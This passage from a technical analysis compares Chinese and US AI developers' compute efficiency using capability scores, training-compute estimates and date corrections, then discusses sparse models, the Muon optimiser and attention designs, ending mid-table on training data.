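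Loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pre-training. The table combines Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with the models' public ECI scores.

| Model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Anthropic's internal index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
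| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by about 15 points. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, yet it scores well below o3. Anthropic built its index by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with Epoch's. But the two sets of scores agree to within about two points for all four models, so the pattern isn't specific to Anthropic's tests.

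The equal losses also support the assumption in Epoch's compute estimate for o1 that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o, since two models with the same base would have the same loss. They don't prove that assumption, because different base models can have similar losses.

Loss is easy to manipulate as well. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still do almost any task. In an efficiency comparison, developers would instead have a reason to lower their loss, which they could do by training on text that resembles the test data.

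Both published curves plot loss against time, not compute. A falling curve could reflect larger training runs, better methods or both, and Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is too vague to separate the two causes. Comparing these models with Chinese ones would require measuring them all on the same text and adjusting for their different tokenizers. Outsiders can already do this for Chinese base models with public weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to test their own models.

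## Comparing capability per unit of compute

To calculate which of two developers got more from its compute, an analyst needs a capability score and a training compute figure for a model from each, an estimate of how much capability extra compute adds, and usually a correction for release dates. For actual pairs of US and Chinese models, the results range from the US model being about three times as efficient to the Chinese model being more than twenty times as efficient. Much of that range comes from which models the analyst picks.

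### The formula

Suppose both developers' models gain b ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute. Model 1 has capability C₁ and training compute F₁, and model 2 has C₂ and F₂. The efficiency ratio R is how many times as much compute the second developer needs as the first to reach the same capability:

log₁₀ R = (C₁ − C₂) ÷ b − log₁₀(F₁ ÷ F₂)

The first term converts the capability gap into compute, and the second accounts for the compute each developer used. For example, let b be 10, and suppose model 1 scores 140 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP while model 2 scores 135 with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The five-point lead corresponds to a factor of 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, in compute. Model 1 also used half as much compute, which doubles the ratio, so R is about 6.3.

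If the two models have the same score, the first term is zero and R is the ratio of their compute. Pairs with similar scores give the most reliable results because an error in b hardly affects them.

The formula assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both developers. Whitfill and colleagues tested something close to this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, measuring capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The relationship was roughly linear, with about the same slope in both families. This supports using the same value of b for a Chinese and an American developer, but only for models of that generation.

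### How much capability a tenfold increase buys

Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from three generations of Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used the same data and methods for every model size, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. On their original scale, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each e-fold increase in compute, or 0.39 units per tenfold increase.

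Using this slope with the ECI requires converting its units. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points and b is about 9.2. The three Llama generations separately give values of b from 6.6 to 11 (all inferred).

With b at 9.2, one ECI point corresponds to about 28% more compute. A nine-point lead corresponds to 9.5 times as much compute, but that multiple would rise to 23 if b were 6.6 and fall to 6.6 if b were 11.

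The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in early 2026 allow a rough check of the converted figure, 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models give a similar figure, 8.4. The first two Llama generations give 15 and 19, but those figures are unreliable because the scores of their smallest models could be about 15 points too high. The converted figure therefore seems reasonable for models released since 2024 and less so for older ones.

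Errors in the compute figures can be larger still. If Epoch grades both figures "confident", each should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, and the ratio between them within a factor of about 5. If one is only "speculative", the ratio is uncertain by a factor of nearly 40. Both calculations assume independent errors. For models with published parameter and token counts, the compute error is much smaller, and the capability scores become the main source of error.

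### Correcting for release date

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model released t years after its rival should need gᵗ times less compute to match it, regardless of which developer built it. An analyst can divide the later model's efficiency advantage by gᵗ to estimate how much of it the later release date doesn't explain.

Chinese models have trailed US ones by about seven months on average. The table shows how much compute a developer would save over seven months at several published rates of algorithmic progress.

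| Estimate | Progress per year | Expected saving over seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pre-training estimate (2024) | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 5.0 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 10.9 times |

A Chinese developer that matched a seven-month-old US model with half the compute would therefore be about on trend at the lowest rate and behind the trend at the higher rates.

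Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold progress a year once post-training is included, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. It supports this wide range partly with a case where the usual method fails. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about a month after Grok 4, and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give progress of 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year. Most of the difference must therefore be due to differences between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

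Each of these rates poses a problem for an efficiency comparison. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. MIRI instead tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. If some of those models are Chinese, a Chinese advantage would raise the measured rate of progress, and correcting with that rate would remove part of that advantage from the comparison.

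The correction may also depend on the kind of model. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, but by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, I infer that a 14-point rise is equivalent to a 33-fold increase. Training compute outside China had been growing about 4.8 times a year, so algorithmic progress would account for the remaining factor of roughly seven, which is close to Ho and colleagues' figure. By the same inference, a 6-point rise is equivalent to only a 4.5-fold increase, which growth in training compute could explain on its own. Comparisons between two models without reasoning may therefore need almost no correction.

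The pairs below use threefold and sixfold progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, which gives the lower figure some support, although one is only a company executive's guess.

### Nine pairs

The table applies the formula with b = 9.2. A ratio above 1 favours the Chinese model, and a ratio below 1 favours the US model. Most of the scores come from Epoch's early 2026 data.

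| Chinese model | US model | US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Chinese lead in ECI points | Efficiency ratio | After date correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B (Sept 2023) | Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 3.2 | −1.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Baichuan 2-13B (Sept 2023) | Llama 2 13B (July 2023) | 0.8 | −3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 7.9 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 11 to 13 |
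| Qwen2.5-72B (Sept 2024) | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 11.5 | 5.3 | 43 | 20 to 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | Phi-4 (Dec 2024) | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | Llama 4 Maverick (Apr 2025) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | 3.2 to 29 | −2.3 | 1.8 to 17 | 2 to 20 |
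| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | gpt-oss-120b (Aug 2025) | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 1.7 |

In its early data, Epoch gives V3 and its March 2025 update a single score of 136.5. In its later data, V3 scores 6.6 points below R1, at about 133. The table uses the later score. Using the combined score instead would more than double V3's ratios.

The two pairs from 2023 give opposite results. Alibaba's model came fairly close to Llama 2 70B with a third of the compute, while Baichuan, another Chinese developer, used more compute than Meta to train a weaker model. Neither result is reliable, because the scores of all these models are uncertain by several points or more.

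### The Llama comparisons

People most often compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, because both developers disclosed their inputs. V3 used about 11.5 times less compute. Five months of progress explains a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which would leave a factor of five to seven if the models were equally capable. V3 also scored higher, which raises the remaining factor to 20 or more.

This result is not very sensitive to the slope, b. A lower slope makes V3's lead worth more compute, but it also implies faster algorithmic progress and therefore a larger correction for date. Ho and colleagues estimate 20-fold progress a year with the lowest slope and fourfold with the highest. Using each slope with its own rate gives a ratio of about 20 in both cases. The two effects cancel only when the later model is also better by several points.

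The choice of US model is a better reason for doubt. Llama 3.1 70B used about a fifth of the compute of the 405B model and scored only 2.7 points lower. Comparing V3 with the 70B model instead reduces the ratio from 20–27 to 8–11. Both Llama models were also dense, when some other developers had already moved to mixture-of-experts designs.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2), helps to show how much compute sparsity could save. The team trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with under 5 billion active parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, with about a seventh of the pre-training compute. If sparsity saved DeepSeek as much, it would account for most of V3's advantage over Llama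 3.1 70B. However, the sparse model also used a new kind of attention, and other estimates of the saving are lower.

The Qwen2.5 comparison avoids this difficulty because both models are dense and have almost the same number of parameters. They also used nearly the same compute, so the whole result comes from Qwen's 4.2-point lead. After the date correction, Alibaba was a little over twice as efficient as Meta. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 12. That range may be too wide, because both models were scored on many of the same tests and their errors are probably related. Even so, a twofold difference is hard to distinguish from no difference.

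Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, provides another check. It scored almost the same as V3 with about a third less compute, but it came out three months later. After the correction, there is little or no difference in efficiency between them. V3's March 2025 update, which came out within two weeks of Maverick, would be at least 1.7 times as efficient as Meta's model.

Phi-4 shows that a US developer could do better than DeepSeek on this measure. Microsoft released it in the same month as V3, and it scored about two points less with under a third of the compute. But Microsoft trained the Phi models on large amounts of synthetic data, and the compute count excludes any larger model used to generate that data. If Phi-4's score were 119, the lower end of its range, V3 would be nearly nine times as efficient as Phi-4.

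### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

In January 2025, investors treated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a break from the existing trend. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that V3 was in line with the expected decline in costs. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to show that the release didn't weaken the case for export controls. Each of these gives him a reason to present DeepSeek's efficiency as modest.

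The argument goes as follows:

1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls by about a factor of four each year. Amodei offers this as a guess.
2. A model trained around the end of 2024 should therefore cost three to four times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.
3. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount that Amodei puts at a factor of two in compute.
4. A developer exactly on trend would therefore have spent about eight times less on V3 than US companies had spent on their models a year earlier.

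Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". The dollar figures are consistent with this, since eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, and Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions.

The other steps are weaker. Amodei says Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay and that the gap between the models was seven to ten months. At a fourfold improvement per year, that gap implies a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times, not three to four. The fourfold rate may also include cheaper or faster hardware, which lowers cost without reducing FLOP.

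The factor of two is harder to check. On the ECI, V3 scored about three points higher than the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one point lower than the October 2024 version. One point corresponds to a factor of about 1.3. Amodei stresses real-world coding and Anthropic's internal tests, where Sonnet may well have been further ahead. He also says the scaling-curve numbers are only a crude average.

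Anthropic's rough remark about cost implies that Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 3 to 26 times as much compute as V3. Adjusting for the October version's small lead and for 7 to 10 months of progress at fourfold a year reduces this ratio to between 0.8 and 9. Amodei could therefore be right that V3 was on trend, but V3 could also have been several times more efficient than the trend.

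DeepSeek's V3 used a little over three times as much compute as V2, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored 7.6 points higher. That gain is equivalent to using 6.6 times as much compute, so DeepSeek roughly doubled its efficiency between the two models, a rate of about three times a year (inferred). V3 was therefore an ordinary improvement on V2. V2 was more unusual, because it matched Llama 3.1 70B with an eighth of the compute and came out first. It also matched Alibaba's Qwen2-72B with a third of the compute, so it was ahead of its Chinese rivals as well.

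### Reasoning models

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much compute as R1. That ratio falls to 4.7 after adjusting for o1's three-point lead, and slightly further after adjusting for the weeks between the releases.

The figure is nearly useless as a measure of efficiency. The o1 estimate is based on GPT-4o's benchmark scores, so R1's apparent advantage is actually over a typical 2024 model. Estimates from scores can also be off by a factor of five, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 24.

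Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better model to compare with R1. It could also reason at length, it came out five weeks later, and Epoch estimated its compute from Anthropic's statement about cost instead of from its scores. The comparison favours DeepSeek by a factor of between 2 and 20, using 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, the figure based on DeepSeek's later disclosure. This is among the stronger pieces of evidence for Chinese efficiency, because even the low end of the range is above 1. However, the low end depends on the reading of "a few" tens of millions of dollars, and the 2.3-point difference in scores is within their margins of error.

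### Open models of 2025

By the summer of 2025, both countries had open-weight models with similar designs. Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b came out within a month of each other and differed by less than a point on the ECI. Their efficiency ratio is between 0.3 and 1.7, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from OpenAI's missing token count.

Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, which would raise the ratio to about 2. But using that much compute would mean training on about 160 trillion tokens, so the lower figures are more believable.

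However, gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering and K2 didn't, which gave the US model an advantage that isn't counted in training compute. Alibaba's reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, released 11 days before gpt-oss-120b, scored 5.6 points higher. It was trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its ratio is between 0.6 and 3. Neither pair shows a clear advantage for either country.

### V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and the Claude bound

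Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. V4-Pro took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including an allowance for post-training, so those Claude models used at most about nine times as much compute. Comparing their efficiency also requires accounting for differences in capability.

Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro, had about the same ECI. If Opus 4.5 was also under the bound, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, DeepSeek's advantage after the date correction was at most a factor of four or five.

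The comparison with Opus 4.8 gives a much tighter limit. Opus 4.8 came out about a month after V4-Pro and scored 8.5 points higher, a lead equivalent to about 8 times as much compute. If it used just under 10²⁶ FLOP, the two developers were about equally efficient. If it used 2 × 10²⁵, Anthropic was roughly four times as efficient. The result depends heavily on the slope, b, because the models' scores are so far apart. At the 10²⁶ bound, DeepSeek is 1.5 times as efficient with the highest slope, and Anthropic is twice as efficient with the lowest.

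K3 is nearly level with Opus 4.8 on the ECI (157.3 against 157.7), so b hardly matters for that pair, and almost all the uncertainty is about compute. The table gives the ratio for each token scenario and for three possible compute values for Opus 4.8. Ratios above 1 favour Moonshot.

| K3's pre-training compute | Opus 4.8 at 10²⁶ FLOP | Opus 4.8 at 5 × 10²⁵ | Opus 4.8 at 2 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
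| 9.7 × 10²⁴ (15.5 trillion tokens) | 9.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (33 trillion tokens) | 4.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 3.1 × 10²⁵ (50 trillion tokens) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

K3 came out about a month and a half later, so ordinary progress accounts for a further factor of about 1.2. K3's score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, which is equivalent to almost a factor of two. Including Moonshot's post-training compute, which is unknown, would also lower every number in the table. The most natural reading of the middle row is that Moonshot has a modest advantage, but equal efficiency fits nearly as well.

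The comparison of Chinese and US efficiency depends on which Chinese model is used. K3 scored 8 points higher than V4-Pro and used about twice as much pre-training compute in the middle scenario. After accounting for three months of progress, this makes Moonshot two to three times as efficient as DeepSeek. An analyst would therefore find Anthropic at least level with China's best using only V4-Pro, but could find it well behind using only K3.

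Both comparisons also depend on Opus 4.8 being one of the models under the bound, which is likely but unconfirmed.

There is no similar pair for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, nearly nine points above K3. Under the middle scenario for K3, and if we ignore the two months between the models, OpenAI would have been as efficient as Moonshot if it had trained Astra with about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used more or less than that.

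### Whether a ratio holds at larger scale

The formula gives the same ratio between two developers at every amount of compute. That is correct only if better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Together, they cut the compute needed to match an older baseline by a factor of 7.9, less than the factor of 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

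Switching to the Transformer from the LSTM, the kind of network that developers mostly used for text before 2017, saved proportionally more compute at larger scales. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times less to reach a better one. By contrast, the smaller improvements to Transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion at every size tested.

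Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped more at larger scales, so a developer with little compute gained much less from them.

There is little evidence for these numbers at frontier scale. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. V3 used roughly a million times more compute than the largest experiment. Chinese and US developers also both use Transformers, so the main example of scale dependence can't explain a difference between them today.

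Small differences in slope would still matter, because they can produce an efficiency gap at high compute that a comparison near 10²⁴ FLOP would not show. Suppose two developers each reach an ECI of 135 with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but one gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and the other gains 9. The efficiency ratio at 135 is 1. The first developer reaches 155 with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the second needs 5 × 10²⁶, so the ratio at 155 is 1.7.

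The scale at which an analyst compares training methods can also change the measured efficiency gain. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the previous year's methods, a gain of about 3.3. But if the company tested the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a gain of 2.5. Similarly, estimating how much compute Anthropic would need to match V4-Pro could give a different ratio from estimating how much DeepSeek would need to match Opus 4.8.

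Most cross-country comparisons pair a Chinese model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP with a larger US model. If returns to compute diminish at larger scales, as the small gap between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B suggests, the larger model will look inefficient even if its developer's methods are equally good. If the best methods work better at scale, the bias runs the other way. Whitfill and colleagues found similar slopes for Llama and Qwen, which is some evidence against a large difference, but the model families they studied don't include a recent frontier model from either country.

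### Which developers are more efficient?

The case that Chinese developers are more efficient rests mainly on DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2024 and early 2025. Their models were more efficient than Meta's dense models, and R1 was more efficient than Claude 3.7 Sonnet under every interpretation of Anthropic's cost. K3 may be a more recent example. The evidence is strong for the comparison with Llama 3.1, where the inputs are public, but Meta was not the most efficient US developer. The advantage also mostly disappears in a comparison with Llama 4 Maverick.

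Epoch AI's essay gives reasons to expect differences in compute efficiency, not measurements of them. Epoch AI leans toward the view that companies with more compute have an advantage in developing new methods, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. It also takes seriously the opposing argument that a shortage of compute might force Chinese companies to use it better. It expects that training on rivals' outputs could reduce the compute a compute-poor company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

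The case that leading US companies are more compute-efficient depends on Anthropic. The comparison of Opus 4.8 with V4-Pro is consistent with Anthropic's belief that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but the company has a stake in that claim, and the K3 comparison suggests the opposite. There is too little evidence on OpenAI and Google to support a claim either way. If Chinese developers train their models for the tests more than US developers do, as Epoch suspects of open-weight developers, all the ratios here understate the relative efficiency of US models.

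There may also be no national difference large enough to detect. Models from the same country, and even from the same company, differ in efficiency by as much as many of the cross-country pairs do. Meta announced Maverick and Scout on the same day, yet Maverick is 3.8 times as efficient as Scout under the formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 20 times as efficient as Grok 3, although Epoch apparently scored Grok 3 without extended reasoning. With differences this large, a twofold gap between countries would be difficult to detect from nine pairs, or even ninety, unless they were a random sample.

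Useful methods also spread quickly between countries. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a US model whose experts follow a DeepSeek design. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* uses the same design and took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train (inferred), roughly a third of the figure for Zhipu's GLM-5. Its developers report that it ranked first or second on most of their agentic and coding benchmarks against four open models, including the newer GLM-5.2, but did worse on expert-level science. Although the developers chose the benchmarks, a team outside both China and the US appears to have reached similar efficiency with largely public methods.

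The evidence best supports the narrow conclusion that some Chinese developers were several times more efficient than Meta in 2024, and that nobody has shown a consistent advantage for either country among the leading models since then. For V4-Pro and the Claude models, one disclosed total for Opus 4.8 would resolve more uncertainty than refining b or the date correction.

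## Why a model may need less compute: design, data and other models' outputs

DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama 3.1 405B in compute efficiency is too large for five months of ordinary progress to explain, so much of it must come from how the two companies built their models. A developer can reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability by changing the model's design, the training method or the data, or by training on a stronger model's outputs. Chinese developers have used all of these methods, but few of the savings are unique to them.

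### Sparser models

The design choice that saves the most compute is using only a small part of the model for each token. Only active parameters add to training FLOP, so a developer can add experts with almost no increase in training compute. The extra experts let the model store more facts and patterns, and the router sends each token to the few that suit it best.

| Model | Total ÷ active parameters | Routed experts ÷ experts used |
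|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 | 56 |

K3 uses a smaller share of its routed experts than K2, but it has a lower ratio of total to active parameters because about half of its active parameters are outside the routed experts.

Moonshot measured the saving on small models before it settled K2's design. According to *Kimi K2*, the models all used eight experts per token, chosen from pools of different sizes. At equal compute, a larger pool always gave a lower loss. To reach a loss of 1.5, models with pools of 64, 128 and 256 experts needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much compute, respectively, as a model with a pool of 384.

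V3 has 256 routed experts per layer and K2 has 384. Moonshot's tests suggest that this extra sparsity reduced K2's compute by a factor of only about 1.15. The tests used 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, at least 3,000 times less than K2's training, so the reduction may differ at full scale.

Moving from a dense model to a sparse one saves much more compute, perhaps as much as the sevenfold difference between the dense and sparse models in *K2-Horizon*. But US developers have since adopted sparse models too. Llama 4 Maverick has about 24 times as many total parameters as active ones, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 23 times as many.

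Outsiders don't know how sparse the leading closed US models are, but people often assume they use one parameter in eight. If that is right, Moonshot's tests suggest that K2's level of sparsity would reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 1.7 compared with theirs (inferred), which could be a real Chinese advantage.

### What sparsity costs

The FLOP count doesn't include the memory that idle experts occupy. Even at 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would barely fit on 18 H800s with 80 gigabytes each (inferred). In its announcement, Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips.

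Sparse models also need more communication between chips. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 answering requests on 192 combinations of server layout, network and ways of dividing the model. Communication took 89% of the time on average, but this partly reflects poor combinations, since the slowest took almost 16 times as long as the fastest. The simulation doesn't cover training, but training requires the same kind of traffic between experts.

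Moonshot reduced this traffic in K3 by halving the length of the list of numbers sent to each routed expert. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) explains that the saved bandwidth lets the model use 16 experts per token. Moonshot also had to spread tokens evenly over the experts, because the other chips sit idle until the busiest one finishes.

Hardware limits can stop a developer from making a model as compute-efficient as it could be. Moonshot found that more experts would have lowered K2's loss further, but stopped at 384 because adding more would have complicated the infrastructure.

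### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's measured errors into adjustments to its parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately, using that parameter's recent history. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters together:

1. It keeps a running average of the adjustments that recent batches call for.
2. A few strong patterns usually dominate this average. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications to bring all the patterns to about the same strength.
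3. It rescales the result and applies it to the matrix.

The Muon optimizer gives weaker patterns a larger share of each adjustment to the model's weights, so the model can learn more from the same tokens. *Kimi K2* reports that Muon "substantially outperforms" AdamW at the same model size and compute, based on Moonshot's earlier Moonlight models. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* also describes better performance with fewer FLOP. These are Moonshot's own results, but DeepSeek later adopted Muon, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

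Muon becomes unstable in large models. When Moonshot trained a model with 9 billion active parameters, some of the scores that attention uses to compare tokens rose above 1,000, a level that often disrupts training. For K2, Moonshot shrank the parameters that produce these scores whenever a score passed 100. The scores returned to a normal range after about 30% of the run.

The Muon optimizer is also available to labs outside China. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it to large models and published the method. DeepSeek then used it for V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it led to faster convergence and more stable training.

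### Cheaper attention

Chinese developers have put a lot of work into making attention more efficient, but most of the savings come when a model processes long texts. At a sequence length of 4,000 tokens, attention took about 12% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute, so a more efficient design could have saved at most that much.

Compressed attention mainly saves memory. Ordinary attention stores separate lists of numbers for each of its parallel units, called heads, while DeepSeek's version stores one short list that all the heads share. According to codepointer, in a K3 layer that uses this design, the shared list is about 42 times smaller than the separate lists would be.

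Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek combined it with compression in V4. With a million tokens of context, V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 7% as much memory for earlier tokens. The saving in operations applies to running the model, and part of it comes from V4-Flash having fewer active parameters.

Linear attention removes the need to look back at individual tokens. For each token, the model produces a query q, a key k and a value v, which are all lists of numbers. A simple form of attention would score each earlier value by how well its key matches the current query, and add up the results:

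(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …

The same sum can be written as q multiplied by a single table, k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + …. The model can update this table as each token arrives and then discard the token's key and value. Standard attention can't do this because it rescales every score in relation to all the others.

In K3, each head's table has 128 rows and 128 columns, however long the text is. This step takes about 0.8 billion FLOP per generated token across the 69 linear layers, which is about 0.4% of the compute for the model's active parameters (both inferred using the operation count in SemiAnalysis's 2026 article on K3's architecture). But a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so Moonshot kept standard attention in the other 24 layers.

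These designs may save more training compute as reinforcement learning moves to longer tasks. K3's reinforcement learning included tasks of up to a million tokens, a length at which V3's kind of attention would use most of the compute. Developers don't publish the average length of their training tasks, so outsiders can't calculate the total saving.

### How a curve becomes a multiple

Developers usually measure a new method's efficiency gain by training a series of small models with and without it, as with K3's attention residuals. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running sum, which dilutes the early layers' contributions. With attention residuals, each layer can give different weights to the outputs of earlier groups of layers.

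jiufengblog's *Attention Residuals* gives the curves that Moonshot fitted to its test models:

Ordinary design: L = 1.891 × C^(−0.057)

Attention residuals: L = 1.870 × C^(−0.058)

Compute is measured here in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With 5.6 units, the new design reaches a loss of 1.692 and the ordinary one reaches 1.714. The ordinary design needs 7.0 units to reach 1.692, so the new design's gain is 7.0 ÷ 5.6 = 1.25. A 1.3% reduction in loss is therefore equivalent here to 25% more compute.

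Small errors in the curves can greatly change the estimated gain at full scale. Extending these two curves to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the middle estimate for K3, raises the gain to about 1.5. If both exponents were 0.057, the gain would be only 1.2 (both gains are inferred). This difference comes from the third decimal place of an exponent that Moonshot fitted to much smaller models.

Researchers also calculate the multiple in different ways, so multiples from different papers aren't directly comparable. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), which tests another way of connecting layers, compares designs at a single loss and finds a gain of 1.30. Its curves include a minimum loss that more compute can't reduce, while Moonshot's don't. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) averages the gain over four model sizes.

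Other teams have had mixed results with attention residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that they lowered loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, close to the 0.022 in the example above. In *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), a model of about 8 billion parameters did worse with them than without, so the gain isn't automatic. That paper proposes a competing design, and its test covered only about 1.3 billion tokens (inferred), so the result is weak evidence about long training runs.

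### Kimi K3's 2.5-fold claim

Moonshot says that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. ArXivIQ's summary of the technical report links the number to a chart of scaling curves, so the claim most likely means that K2's methods would need 2.5 times as much pre-training compute to reach the same loss. If K3 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model built with K2's methods would have needed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

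The abstract of *Kimi K3* attributes the gain to the new architecture and to better training and data, but doesn't divide it between them. Attention residuals might account for a factor of 1.25. Increasing the expert ratio from 48 to 56 would contribute another factor of about 1.05 if the trend in Moonshot's K2 tests continued. That would leave a factor of about 1.9 for linear attention, changes to Muon, data and everything else (inferred). This breakdown assumes the gains multiply, which they often don't.

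The capability scores are consistent with the claim, but they don't test it well. K3 scored 9.1 ECI points higher than K2.5, which has K2's architecture. With the usual slope and the middle estimate of K3's compute, K3 is a little under three times as efficient as K2.5. The other token scenarios give about 1.8 to 6 times. These efficiency estimates are all inferred, and they include improvements in post-training, which the scaling curves leave out.

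A 2.5-fold gain isn't unusual for a year's work. K3 came out a year after K2, and the earlier estimate of pre-training progress was threefold a year. By that estimate, Moonshot improved at about the same rate as the field, or slightly more slowly.

The claim also doesn't compare K3 with any US model. Suppose a US developer was as efficient as Moonshot in July 2025, and Moonshot became 2.5 times as efficient over the next year, as it claims. If the US developer became three times as efficient over the same year, it would now be 1.2 times as efficient as Moonshot. If it only doubled its efficiency, Moonshot would now be 1.25 times as efficient as the US developer.

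### Better data

Training data can raise capability without changing the FLOP count at all. Moonshot tested this by training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text in different ways and then asking it factual questions:

| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated 10 times | 23.8% |
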